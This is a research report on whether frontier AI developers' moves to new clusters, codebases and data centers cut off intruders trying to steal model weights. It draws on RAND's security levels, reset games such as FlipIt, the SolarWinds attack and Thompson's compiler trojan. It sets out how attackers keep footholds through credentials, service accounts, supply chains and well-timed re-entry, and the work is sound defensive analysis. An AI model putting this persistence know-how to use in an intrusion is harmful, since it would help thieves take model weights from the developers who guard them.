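# Whether new clusters and codebases for each AI model generation break an attacker's foothold

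## What a foothold is and why model generations matter

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's consent, so companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reason to guard these files. These companies also keep replacing their models with newer ones. Each new model has new weights, and the developer may train it on newer machines, in another data center, with rewritten code and partly different staff.

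Suppose a foreign intelligence service has broken into a developer's network and can read the weights of this year's model. The developer then trains its next model in another building, with new code. If the intruder relies on a hidden program on the old machines, he probably loses access. If he has an engineer's working login, it may well work on the new systems, because the engineer will need to use them too.

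No intruder is publicly known to have followed an AI developer from one training run to the next, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts. Many of those from national security said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

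### The systems involved

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes and sit mostly in data centers. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart says researchers sometimes still keep them on their own hardware and laptops, though she expects developers to reduce this. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights. If a machine fails in the sixth week, the engineers restart from the last checkpoint and lose only hours of work. A thief who copies a late checkpoint has something close to the finished model.

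The training cluster is the set of linked machines that do the training, for example a hall of AI chips that work on one model for months. The training stack is the code, libraries and tools that run the job. Identity providers and service accounts also matter for whether an intruder can keep access. An identity provider is the central system that decides who or what may sign in to all the others. An engineer who signs in once in the morning and then opens her email, the code and the cluster relies on it each time. A service account is an account that a program uses. For example, the nightly job that copies checkpoints to backup storage needs one with permission to read the weights. Because no person normally uses that account, an intruder's use of it is easier to miss.

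In this report, a model generation is a newly trained frontier model whose weights would be worth stealing in their own right. A point release counts only if its weights are new.

RAND lists five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the service customers reach over the internet, and installations that a separate organization runs on its own premises. A new training cluster replaces the training environment, but the finished model still has to be copied to at least some of the others, and an intruder in one of those can wait for it to arrive.

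### From first entry to stolen weights

A foothold is any working means of access that an intruder keeps inside an organization, such as malware, a stolen password or an account he created. Persistence means keeping that foothold through events that might end it. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in the American nonprofit's public catalog for security teams, covers techniques for keeping access across "restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". A move to a new cluster is also an interruption, and a far larger one than a restart.

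Eviction means removing every foothold an intruder has at a given time. A developer that wipes an infected server but misses an extra account the intruder created has not evicted the intruder. Re-entry means breaking in again after losing access, for instance by fooling a different employee some months later. The two need separate treatment because the chance that access survives into the next generation and the chance of regaining it afterwards depend on different things.

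*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview in which the RAND study's lead author breaks a theft into stages. The attacker first gets into the network, perhaps through a message that makes an employee's computer run the attacker's code. He then moves from that computer to the company's servers, a step security staff call lateral movement. Next he has to overcome whatever protects the weights themselves, such as encryption, and copy the file out. He has to avoid notice throughout.

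A move to a new cluster breaks the path from the employee's computer to the weights and may add new protections around the weights, but it doesn't affect the computer itself. An intruder who still has access on the office side therefore has to repeat only the later stages, which is a real setback but a smaller one than starting from outside.

The size of the setback depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, from OC1, roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, a state's top-priority operation with about 1,000 specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion. It also defines five corresponding security levels. A system at SL1 can likely stop OC1 attackers, and so on up to SL5, where a developer could plausibly claim to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would likely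 take help from the national security community.

The intelligence service in the opening example belongs in OC4 or OC5. An OC4 operation is comparable to 100 people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million, and the most capable states can run more than 100 of these annually. Such an attacker has the resources to try again after a move. An OC5 operation, which by definition runs for years, can also plan for the move.

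### Why the next model is worth stealing too

Nevo cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. When he spoke in 2024, running a large model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals a model pays only to run it, escapes the developer's monitoring, and can train away the built-in refusals.

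The thief's copy falls behind newer models, however. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. A thief with only the older model would have stayed near the lower figure unless he could improve it himself. This has become more plausible, since the report also found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training.

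Rodriguez asked Nevo whether this aging limits the value of stolen weights. Nevo answered that it depends on the thief's purpose. If countries are competing to have the most capable models, aging matters, although a single theft might still advance the attacker by years. He thought aging made almost no difference for misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after the company has released a better one.

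Nevo's answer on misuse assumes that the stolen model is already dangerous. If it is, a single theft is enough, and moving to a new cluster afterwards cannot undo it. If this year's model isn't dangerous enough but next year's is, a terrorist group has the same reason as a rival state to want next year's model, so it matters for both whether their old access carries over.

A state could arguably also get lasting benefit from a single theft. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, internal models built to automate AI research or supply training data could help Chinese developers create next-generation models of their own. This is a forecast without a measured case to support it, though the argument gets stronger as models get better at research. The thief would also still need his own chips and engineers to build the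 next model, whereas a second theft would give him a finished one.

Know-how is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to the techniques and design knowledge behind them. Stolen weights give a thief one model he can use at once, whereas he can apply a stolen training method to several generations of his own models if he has the computing power, data and talent. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, though individual methods stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) likewise rates the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately. The distinction matters here because a developer can secure the new weights in a new building while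 the methods that produced them remain in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads.

### Two views of what a move does

On one view, an intruder loses most of what they had each time a developer moves to a new model generation. Their malware sits on machines that the new project does not use, the paths they mapped lead to the old cluster, and the code they studied no longer runs. The new cluster may belong to a different cloud company, with its own network and security. The intruder has to break in again, which takes time and risks discovery, and by the time they succeed the developer may be close to the next move. A developer that replaces its systems faster than an intruder can learn them would then get some protection without having planned it.

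The opposing view is that an attacker's access depends mostly on systems that carry over from one cluster to the next. Engineers keep their laptops and accounts. The same identity provider admits them to both the old cluster and the new one, because nobody wants to set up thousands of employees again every time a data center opens. Service accounts keep their rights because programs stop working without them. The move may therefore not hinder an intruder who controls the identity provider or an administrator's account within it. On this view, new partners can even increase the risk. A talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recounts how Chinese intruders stole many of the plans for an American fighter aircraft by breaking into some of the less secure companies in the project and using that access to reach others. The case shows that access can spread from one organization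 to another, but not whether it outlasts a rebuild.

Both views can be right about different developers, depending on whether the new environment accepts credentials, software images or administrator accounts from the old one without fresh verification. A clean rebuild, which accepts none of these unverified, would come close to what the first view describes, but new machines behind the same sign-on page would not.

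### Malware, credentials and knowledge

RAND treats running unauthorized code, misusing existing credentials and undermining the access-control system as separate categories of attack, and warns that defending against one does not make up for weak defenses against another. This matters for a move to a new cluster or codebase, which can remove an intruder's malware but leave their credentials working.

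Malware is the kind of foothold most closely tied to particular machines. If the developer moves to new servers, malware on the old ones stays behind, but the new machines can still be infected by software they fetch from a source the intruder controls. The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, shows how this works. Intruders whom Nevo links to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and tampered with the system that assembled its product. The source code the company's programmers saw was legitimate, but the finished product contained a backdoor. About 18,000 organizations installed it through ordinary updates, and the intruders picked more than 200 of them for further attack. The intruders had undetected access for about 14 months. A customer that moved to new servers during that time and installed the same update would have let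 them in again. AI developers face a similar risk in the training stack, which Nevo describes as having enormous, sprawling dependencies on outside software. Rewriting the developer's own code helps little if the tools that build it, or the libraries it depends on, stay the same.

Credentials carry over to a new cluster more easily, because a password, key or login token works wherever a system accepts it. If the new cluster relies on the old identity provider, it accepts every account there, including any the intruder created. MITRE notes that such accounts, including cloud accounts, can maintain an intruder's access without a remote-access tool on the machine. If the intruder relied on such an account, a search of the new servers for malware would find nothing. The developer would have to check the accounts one by one and ask who needs each of them, which is slower than wiping disks.

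Knowledge of how the organization works gives an intruder no access by itself and does not help a foothold survive, but it can make re-entry quicker. An intruder who has lost everything else may still know which administrators approve access, which contractor runs the backups and what sort of message the staff will answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how feasible various attacks on know-how were. The experts judged several to be within reach of even the weakest attackers, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering (tricking staff) and risks from former employees. These work mainly through failures of people and process, which a new data center does not correct on its own. The ratings are the opinions of a small group, and they concern the theft of methods, not of weights. Staff turnover makes some of what an intruder has learned out of date,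 but it also adds to the number of people outside the company who know how it works.

A recruited employee does not fit neatly under any of these headings, since he has valid credentials and current knowledge and needs no malware. In an example with made-up numbers, Nevo supposes that 50 employees can read the weights and that the chief executive is 98 percent sure of each. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is then 0.98^50, a little over a third, assuming the employees are independent of one another. If one of them is working for somebody else and the developer assigns him to the next model, he will get access to the new cluster through the normal process.

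## What theory says about resets and repeated break-ins

When a developer moves to a new cluster, it restores a system without knowing whether anyone has broken into it, as security staff do on a smaller scale when they reinstall a server or change a password. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game, which other researchers have since extended. None of these games uses data from AI developers, so they cannot establish how often an intruder keeps access, but they do show what that depends on.

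### Two players and one resource

In the game FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, which could be a password, a server or a whole network. Each has a button, and whoever pressed last controls the resource. Neither player sees the other's presses, so a player can find out who was in control only by pressing. A player's score is the share of time in control minus a penalty for each press. When the resource is a whole network, a press by the attacker stands for a campaign that ends in a thorough breach, and a press by the defender stands for a complete cleanup, with new passwords for all staff and fresh software on every critical server.

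In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals without knowing each other's timing. Suppose the defender resets *a* times a year and the attacker moves *b* times a year, with *b* less than *a*. The attacker then moves in a fraction *b/a* of the intervals between resets, and never twice in the same one. His move is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so on average he holds the resource for half of it. He therefore holds it for a fraction *b/(2a)* of the time overall. When the attacker is faster, the same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives the defender *a/(2b)* and the attacker the remaining 1 − *a/(2b)*.

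With yearly resets and an attack every two years, the attacker holds the resource 25 percent of the time. If he attacks every three months instead, he holds it 87.5 percent of the time. He attacks eight times as often but holds the resource only 3.5 times as long, because many of the extra attacks hit a resource he already controls.

If both players choose their rates to get the best score, the one whose moves take less off his score does better. Suppose a reset takes half as much off the defender's score as a break-in takes off the attacker's, with both deductions measured in time of control. At the equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing his rate, the attacker holds the resource a quarter of the time, but the deductions for his break-ins cancel that gain.

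A defender can also reset so often that attacking is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a break-in is worthwhile only if it gives the attacker at least six months of control. If the defender resets more than once a year, the attacker expects less than six months from each break-in and is better off stopping.

For this reason van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make resets cheap, for example by running software on virtual machines that staff can restore from a clean copy. A new training cluster is an extremely expensive reset, but the developer is paying for it anyway to get a better model, so security adds only the cost of not carrying old accounts and software across. However, the developer can't choose when to reset, because the training schedule determines when it moves to a new cluster. Resets at that pace also probably wouldn't make a state give up, since an intelligence service may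 value the model at far more than the cost of a few break-ins.

### An attacker who notices the reset

The 25 percent figure assumes that the attacker cannot tell when the defender resets. In practice he often can, because his stolen password stops working. Van Dijk and colleagues show that if resets follow a regular schedule, an attacker who learns the time of the last one can work out when the next is due, strike right after it, and control the resource nearly all the time with only one attack per reset. Driving him out takes twice as many resets as before, or more than two a year if the effort of a break-in is worth six months of control to him.

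The defender can respond by resetting at random times. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the time since the last reset does not help predict the next one. When resets come at an average rate λ and the attacker moves at regular intervals of length *d*, he holds the resource for a share (1 − e^(−λ*d*))/(λ*d*) of the time. With an average of one reset a year and one attack a year, this comes to 63 percent, instead of nearly 100. But random resets help an attacker who cannot see when they happen. If he attacks every two years, his share rises from 25 to 43 percent, because some of the gaps between resets are very long. In simulations, a defender who waited a fixed minimum time plus a random time scored 15 to 140 percent better than one whose waits were purely random.

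*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, recommends changing even ordinary passwords at random times instead of following the common 90-day rule. It also advises defenders to hide from attackers when a reset took place. An AI developer would find both hard to do, since it can't schedule a training run at random and can't easily conceal a new data center from someone inside its network.

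A more important limit here is that random timing protects the defender only if the attacker must spend resources on a new attack to learn about a reset. An intruder who can try his old login every morning without spending any will notice a reset within a day and can begin the next break-in at once. The only remaining delay is the time the break-in takes, which the basic game sets at zero. This delay is arguably the main protection a developer can get from changing clusters. It may be long if the new environment is unfamiliar to the intruder, and close to zero if one of his accounts also works there.

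### Several ways in

An intruder usually has more than one way in, such as an engineer's password, a service account and a program on a server. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to several resources and compares the case where the attacker needs only one of them with the case where he needs them all.

When one compromised account is enough for an attacker to get in, the defender should reset all the accounts together. Suppose there are five such accounts. The defender resets each one once a year on average, and the attacker captures each one once every two years on average, all at random times. If the defender resets the accounts separately, each is clean two thirds of the time, but all five are clean at once only (2/3)^5, or 13 percent, of the time. If the defender resets them together, the system is clean whenever the most recent event was a reset. There is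 an average of one joint reset and 2.5 captures a year, so the system is clean 1/3.5, or 29 percent, of the time. That is more than double the clean time for the same number of account resets.

Resetting credentials at different times works better than resetting them together when the attacker needs all of them. Suppose that reading the weights requires the credentials of two administrators, and that the attacker captures both in one operation about once a year. If the defender resets both together once a year, the attacker has the pair half the time. If the defender resets each once a year at different times, the attacker can lose a credential at either of two resets a year, and he has the pair a third of the time.

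*Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart) covers the cases in between, where the attacker needs *t* out of *n* resources. He attacks one resource at a time, at random moments with an average rate λ, and the defender resets at an average rate μ. If every reset restores all the resources, the attacker is in control for a fraction (λ/(λ+μ))^*t* of the time, because the last *t* events must all have been attacks. This fraction doesn't depend on *n*. If each reset restores only one resource, picked at random, the attacker holds each resource with probability λ/(λ+μ), and he is in control whenever he holds at least *t* of the *n*.

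The table applies these formulas to five resources and an attacker who makes one attack a year on average.

| Resources the attacker needs | One full reset a year | One single reset a year | Five single resets a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 50% | 97% | 60% |
| 3 of 5 | 13% | 50% | 4% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 3% | 0.01% |

It is fair to compare one full reset a year with five single ones, since both restore five resources. The full reset is better for the defender if the attacker needs only one resource, and the single resets are better if he needs three or more, which agrees with Laszka and colleagues' result. Some of the gap comes from a difference in the rules, because the attacker works through the resources in order under full resets but picks at random under single ones. Letting him pick at random in both games narrows the gap but does not change the ranking.

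Leslie and colleagues also ask when an attacker would give up. They measure each player's costs relative to what control is worth to that player. Under full resets, an attacker who needs *t* resources has a reason to attack at equilibrium only if his cost per attack, divided by the defender's cost per reset, is below 1/(*t* − 1). If he needs three resources, he gives up once his cost per attack is more than half the defender's cost per reset. If he needs just one, no cost ratio is high enough to make him give up. The defender could still force him out by resetting more often, though this may cost more than it is worth.

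Both situations probably arise in a theft of weights. Any one of many accounts may be enough to get into the office network, while a well-protected weights file may require several permissions together. For the office accounts, in theory, it is better to change everything at the same time, but a move to a new cluster often doesn't do this. If a developer opens its new cluster in March and renews its service accounts in September, an intruder with one of the old service accounts can use it in the months between to create new access on the new cluster. The games treat each resource as a separate contest, but in a real network one foothold helps an intruder gain the next, so staggered resets are likely to be worse than the table suggests.

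### Resets that leave something behind

In the theory described so far, every reset works perfectly on whatever it is applied to. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a variant in which a reset may fail. The defender can either patch a machine, which takes little effort, or reinstall its software, and the attacker can use either a published weakness or one that nobody else knows about. Patching removes the attacker only if they used the published weakness, while reinstalling removes them in either case. A move to a new cluster could resemble either patching or reinstalling, depending on how much the developer copies over.

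Farhang and Grossklags (2016), in *FlipLeakage*, model a game with imperfect resets. The attacker gains control of the resource gradually, collecting some information along the way, and reaches full control after a time that neither side knows in advance. After a reset he keeps a share α of the control he had, where α ranges from 0 for a perfect reset to 1 for a reset that achieved nothing. This share can stand for surviving access or for knowledge that makes the next attempt easier. Farhang and Grossklags count new keys, reinstalled systems and reassigned security staff as resets.

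A rough example shows how much α can matter. Suppose an attacker starting from nothing needs ten months of steady progress to gain full control, and the defender resets once a year. After a perfect reset, the attacker has full control for two months of the year. If he keeps 60 percent of his progress, he needs only four more months and has full control for the other eight.

In this game, the attacker also keeps any information he learned before a reset, such as a training method or a list of administrators. Numerical examples in the paper suggest that a defender should reset more often when the attacker can reach full control quickly, and less often when resets are expensive. Both results rest on simplifying assumptions. The defender resets on a fixed schedule, the attacker always starts again immediately, and α stays the same from one round to the next, although an AI developer might copy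 nearly everything across in one move and very little in another.

### Why time in control is the wrong measure

All of these games reward the attacker mainly for time in control. That suits a spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's email, but not a thief who needs to copy a model's weights only once. Van Dijk and colleagues present FlipIt as a model for attackers who want lasting control, as opposed to a one-time mission.

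An attacker can steal a model in a much larger share of years than the share of time he is in control. With yearly resets and an attack every two years, the attacker is in control 25 percent of the time because he gets in during half of the years and stays for six months on average. If he needs two weeks to find and copy the weights, he succeeds in about 48 percent of the years. The faster attacker, who is in control 87.5 percent of the time, gets in every year and steals every model, provided a finished model is available while he has access.

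That condition can also make time in control overstate the harm to the defender. An intruder who spends eight months on a cluster while engineers install and test it, but loses access before training is well advanced, leaves without a usable model. The relevant measure is whether he can reach the weights at some point when they are worth taking, counted once per generation.

### Survival and re-entry across generations

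The calculation that follows counts generations instead of time. It is this report's own illustration, and all of its inputs are made up.

Suppose an intruder has five separate paths into a developer's systems, and each has a 20 percent chance of surviving the move to the next model generation. If the paths survive or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. The intruder therefore has a 67 percent chance of keeping at least one path, even though the move closes four of the five on average. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, the developer would have to cut each path's chance of survival to about 2 percent.

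Independence is a strong assumption. If all five paths depend on the same sign-on system, they may survive or fail together, and the chance that at least one survives drops back to 20 percent. In an intermediate case, half of all moves might be careful, with a 5 percent survival chance for each path, and half careless, with a 35 percent chance. The average for a single path is still 20 percent, but the chance that at least one of the five survives is 56 percent. Correlation therefore helps the defender if each path's survival chance is held fixed. But a shared sign-on system may still be bad for security, because it may be what raises each path's survival chance from 20 percent to 90.

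An intruder can also come back after losing everything. Let *q* be the survival chance, meaning the chance that an intruder with access to one generation has it at the next as well, and let *r* be the re-entry chance, the chance that an intruder without access gains it by the next generation. If *p* is the share of generations he reaches in the long run, he reaches the next one either after having access (*p* × *q*) or after not having it ((1 − *p*) × *r*). Setting *p* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r* and solving gives

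*p* = *r*/(1 − *q* + *r*).

With *q* at 0.67, the intruder reaches 60 percent of generations if his re-entry chance, *r*, is 0.5, and 23 percent if it is 0.1. A perfect wipe at every move leaves him in the same position as someone who never had access, so *q* equals *r* and the shares fall to 50 and 10 percent. Perfect wipes therefore protect only one more model in ten from an intruder who gets back in easily, but they cut the share by more than half for one who finds it hard.

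Setting *q* to 0.67 slightly favors the developer, because it counts only footholds that survive. An intruder who loses all five paths may still break in again before the next model is finished. If his chance of doing so is *r*, the same as for anyone without a foothold, *q* becomes 0.67 + 0.33*r*, and his long-run shares rise to 75 and 25 percent.

A foothold raises an attacker's chance of stealing the next model by the difference between *q* and *r*. With *q* at 0.67, that is 17 percentage points if *r* is 0.5 and 57 points if *r* is 0.1. The advantage shrinks by the same factor with every generation, so when *r* is 0.1 it falls from 57 points for the next model to 32 for the one after and 19 for the third. Over all later generations, access today yields on average about 1.3 extra stolen models if *r* is 0.1, and about 0.2 if *r* is 0.5. Keeping a foothold therefore matters most to attackers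 who would struggle to break in again, and less to a service that can break in whenever it likes.

For attackers who want any one dangerous model, *q* hardly matters. An outsider who starts without access has a 1 − (1 − *r*)^5 chance of reaching at least one of the next five generations, however thoroughly the developer cleans up between them. That chance is 97 percent if *r* is 0.5 and 41 percent if *r* is 0.1. But *q* does matter if only the fifth of those models is dangerous.

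The formula keeps *q* and *r* constant, but in practice both probably change. An evicted intruder keeps his knowledge of the company, so his *r* is probably higher than a newcomer's even after a perfect wipe. But a developer that discovers him will probably tighten its defenses, lowering both numbers. Nobody has measured either number for an AI developer.

### Clean code and compromised tools

A reset can also fail because the developer uses parts of the old system to build the new one. Cryptographers face this problem when they replace secret keys at regular intervals so that a theft in one period does not expose the others. As van Dijk and colleagues note, forward-secure schemes protect the keys of past periods but not those of future ones. Other schemes protect both, but they require a second party to take part in every update. The parallel with a new cluster is loose, but it suggests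 that a developer needs something the intruder never controlled to start clean.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Thompson (1984), whose Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack on the C compiler, the program that translates C source code into the machine code a computer runs. *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* summarizes the attack's two parts. First, when the altered compiler translates the login program, it adds a secret way in for the attacker. Second, when it translates the compiler's own source code, it inserts the code for both steps into the new compiler.

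The second part lets the attacker remove every trace from the source code. An engineer who distrusts the compiler would find nothing wrong in its source or in the login program's. If she rebuilds the compiler from that source, she has to use the existing compiler, which passes the tricks on to the new one. In a passage quoted in the Daring Fireball blog post *Ken Thompson* (2015), Thompson adds that he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead, and that such flaws get harder to detect at lower levels.

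A developer that rewrites its training stack and then builds it with tools copied from the old environment is in the same position as the engineer. The SolarWinds attack worked in a similar way, but it needed only a build system that the company kept using, not a compiler that reproduces itself.

New code can still break this kind of attack. According to the extract that LeFebvre (1985) posted in *Trojan horses*, Thompson's compiler mistranslates source code only when the code matches a particular pattern. If the developer rewrites the targeted program, the pattern may no longer match, in which case the attack fails. This gives some support to the view that a new codebase disrupts an intruder, but less for standard parts such as login programs, encryption libraries and compilers, which a developer has little reason to rewrite for each model.

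The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed the main technical reply, diverse double-compiling, in his doctoral dissertation. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave exactly as the source code prescribes, even if its machine code differs from the suspect compiler's. The tester then uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden trick, the output should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. A hidden trick would normally show up as a difference.

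The test works only if the second compiler does not contain the same trick, though it can have other faults. Compilation must also produce identical output every time, which even a timestamp in the file can prevent. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but somebody still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless. The result covers only the programs the tester included, and the operating system and hardware underneath may have problems too. More basically, an AI developer cannot run the test on a chip maker's proprietary compiler unless the chip maker hands over the source code.

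## What frontier developers replace, and how often

Moving to a new model generation ends an intruder's access only if the developer replaces whatever that access depends on. Developers replace training code, data centers, cloud partners and staff, and each change removes different footholds. But they rarely change all four at once, and they now release models more often than they change their main training site.

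### What Meta and xAI rebuilt

Meta made the clearest public claim of a fresh start. On April 8, 2026, it released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit it set up under Alexandr Wang after Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. Wang wrote that day that Meta had rebuilt its AI stack from scratch nine months earlier, with "new infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines", as The Next Web reported in *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026).

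Meta's technical account is narrower. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months of work on the company's "pretraining stack" and lists improvements to model architecture, optimization and data selection. Pre-training is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Meta claims it can now match one of its Llama 4 models with less than a tenth of the computing power. An intruder who had studied the Llama code would therefore have had a lot to relearn.

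Wang did not explain what he meant by infrastructure. The only data center Meta names in its post is Hyperion in Louisiana, which it presents as an investment in further growth. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large data centers, estimates that Hyperion had no working AI chips in April 2026, so Meta must have trained Muse Spark elsewhere.

The other company to announce a fresh start was xAI, which makes the Grok models. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI. In March, Musk wrote that xAI was being "rebuilt from the foundations up" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). He didn't name any systems, and the changes reporters described were to people and management. The company kept its data centers. Before its stock-market listing, SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*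 that it was running both Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and the newer Colossus 2.

OpenAI made a similar claim when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It said it had spent two years rebuilding its entire deep-learning stack and had designed a supercomputer for it with Microsoft. It had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run of the new system, so at least two models used the same rebuilt stack. Meta also plans to reuse its new stack. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes a "scaling ladder" on which each model tests the methods for a larger one.

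None of these companies said it had also replaced its sign-on system, code-hosting service or office network. This is weak evidence that they kept these systems, because companies seldom publish such details. The work they described didn't require replacing them, which is a better reason to think they were kept. Meta has more than 70,000 employees, most of whom don't train models, and it wouldn't need to give them all new accounts to adopt a better training method.

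Rewriting the stack removes malicious code from the files that engineers replace and makes some of the intruder's knowledge out of date. It doesn't change accounts, laptops or the code-hosting service, so an intruder who can read the code on that service can follow the rewrite as it happens. Meta's engineers compared their new methods on a series of small models to predict how larger ones would perform. Someone reading their files over those nine months could have known the new stack almost as well as the old one by the time the main training run began.

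### How many models share a training site

A developer can make a new model without a new pre-training run by further training an existing base model, the product of pre-training. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards success. Further training changes the weights, so the result can count as a new model generation, but the developer has less reason to move to a new cluster.

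If The Next Web is right, OpenAI went 14 months between its new base models GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, while releasing a new version every month or two for much of that time. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* lists five releases between the two: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated April 23, 2026.

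The table lists selected releases up to July 2026 alongside the training sites. The opening dates are Epoch AI's estimates of when each site first had working AI chips.

| Model | Release | New base model? | Training site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes | Unknown, but Abilene was not yet open |
| OpenAI GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | August 2025 to early 2026 | Apparently not | Unknown |
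| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes | Abilene, Texas (opened September 2025) |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes | Unknown, but Prometheus was not yet open |
| Meta Muse Spark | April 2026 | Yes | Unknown; Meta's largest was Prometheus, Ohio (opened October 2025) |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; Prometheus was still the largest |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; the newest was Colossus 2, Memphis (opened October 2025) |
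| SpaceXAI Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; Colossus 2 was still the newest |

GPT-5.5 is the only model whose training site the developer has confirmed. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it trained the model at Abilene, but not whether this included pre-training. The site had been running for seven months, which may have been long enough for both pre-training and later training. If OpenAI pre-trained the model elsewhere, it must have copied the base model's weights to Abilene for further training.

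The dates may also be imprecise, because Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts a site as operational from the first sign of live electrical load or operation, but a developer may not start its next big training run there until months later.

Even so, the two most recent pairs in the table suggest that new models often don't get new sites. Muse Spark 1.1 came three months after the first version, according to Fortune (2026). Grok 4.5 followed Grok 4.3 by about the same interval, and in that time SpaceXAI enlarged Colossus 2 instead of opening a third site. Musk also plans to release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to the website AskFuzz, citing NDTV Profit. If he does, new models will come out much faster than new sites can open, since SpaceX's fastest first cluster took 91 days to bring online, enough time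 for about three monthly models.

A made-up example shows how much staying at one site helps an intruder. Suppose a developer trains four generations at the same site, and an intruder with access to one generation has a 95 percent chance of keeping it for the next. An intruder who starts with the first generation would reach 3.7 of the four on average. If the developer moved before every generation and the chance of keeping access fell to 20 percent each time, the average would be 1.2.

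### Old and new data centers side by side

A new data center can cut an intruder off from the malware, tampered equipment and bribed technicians he relied on in the old one. But these footholds become worthless only if the developer stops using the old data center for models worth stealing. Developers want all the computing power they can get, so they have little reason to stop.

A "new" data center is often an addition to an old one. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It lists eight increases between September 2024 and May 2026. In four of them, a site took the lead for the first time, and in the other four, a current or former leader expanded. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, regained the lead twice by expanding. An extension may well have the same operator, management software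 and maintenance staff as the buildings beside it, although Epoch AI notes that buildings at one site may or may not share a network.

Developers also use several sites at once. In May 2026, OpenAI was using at least five sites with working AI chips, four of them Microsoft's. By mid-2026, Anthropic was using six, which belonged to Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack. One of these was Colossus 1, a building that another developer fitted out, so Anthropic has to trust that nobody left an implant in the hardware.

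A developer can use the same data center for experiments, training and serving models to customers. Any older data center that still serves customers needs a copy of the newest model's weights, even if the model was trained elsewhere. An intruder already there therefore doesn't have to break into the new training cluster to be at a site that holds those weights.

Meta's Prometheus site shows how closely developers can link their buildings. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) describes it as 27 data centers on six campuses. Five lie within 6 kilometers of one another, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometers away. A signal takes 1 to 10 microseconds to cross one region of the network but at least 500 microseconds to reach a site 100 kilometers away. Pre-training needs synchronized machines, so Meta can keep it within one region and spread reinforcement learning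 much more widely. Meta also plans to connect other campuses up to 2,000 kilometers apart.

This creates a security risk because, in reinforcement learning, the machines that attempt the tasks need a recent copy of the model. If a developer spreads this work over several sites, it has to keep sending them updated weights during training. An intruder at any of them might then steal a nearly finished model without reaching the cluster that did the pre-training. Kan and colleagues describe what the network makes possible, but they don't say where Meta trained Muse Spark.

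Meta probably did the first months of its nine-month rebuild on older machines. The rebuild began around July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus had no working AI chips until October. If the engineers later moved to Prometheus, they would have needed to bring at least their code, and probably some data and test models.

### New cloud partners

An intruder could reach a cloud customer's machines through the provider's administrators, support staff or management software. A developer that changes providers leaves footholds of this kind behind, but not those in its own accounts and laptops, which its engineers use to set up the new environment.

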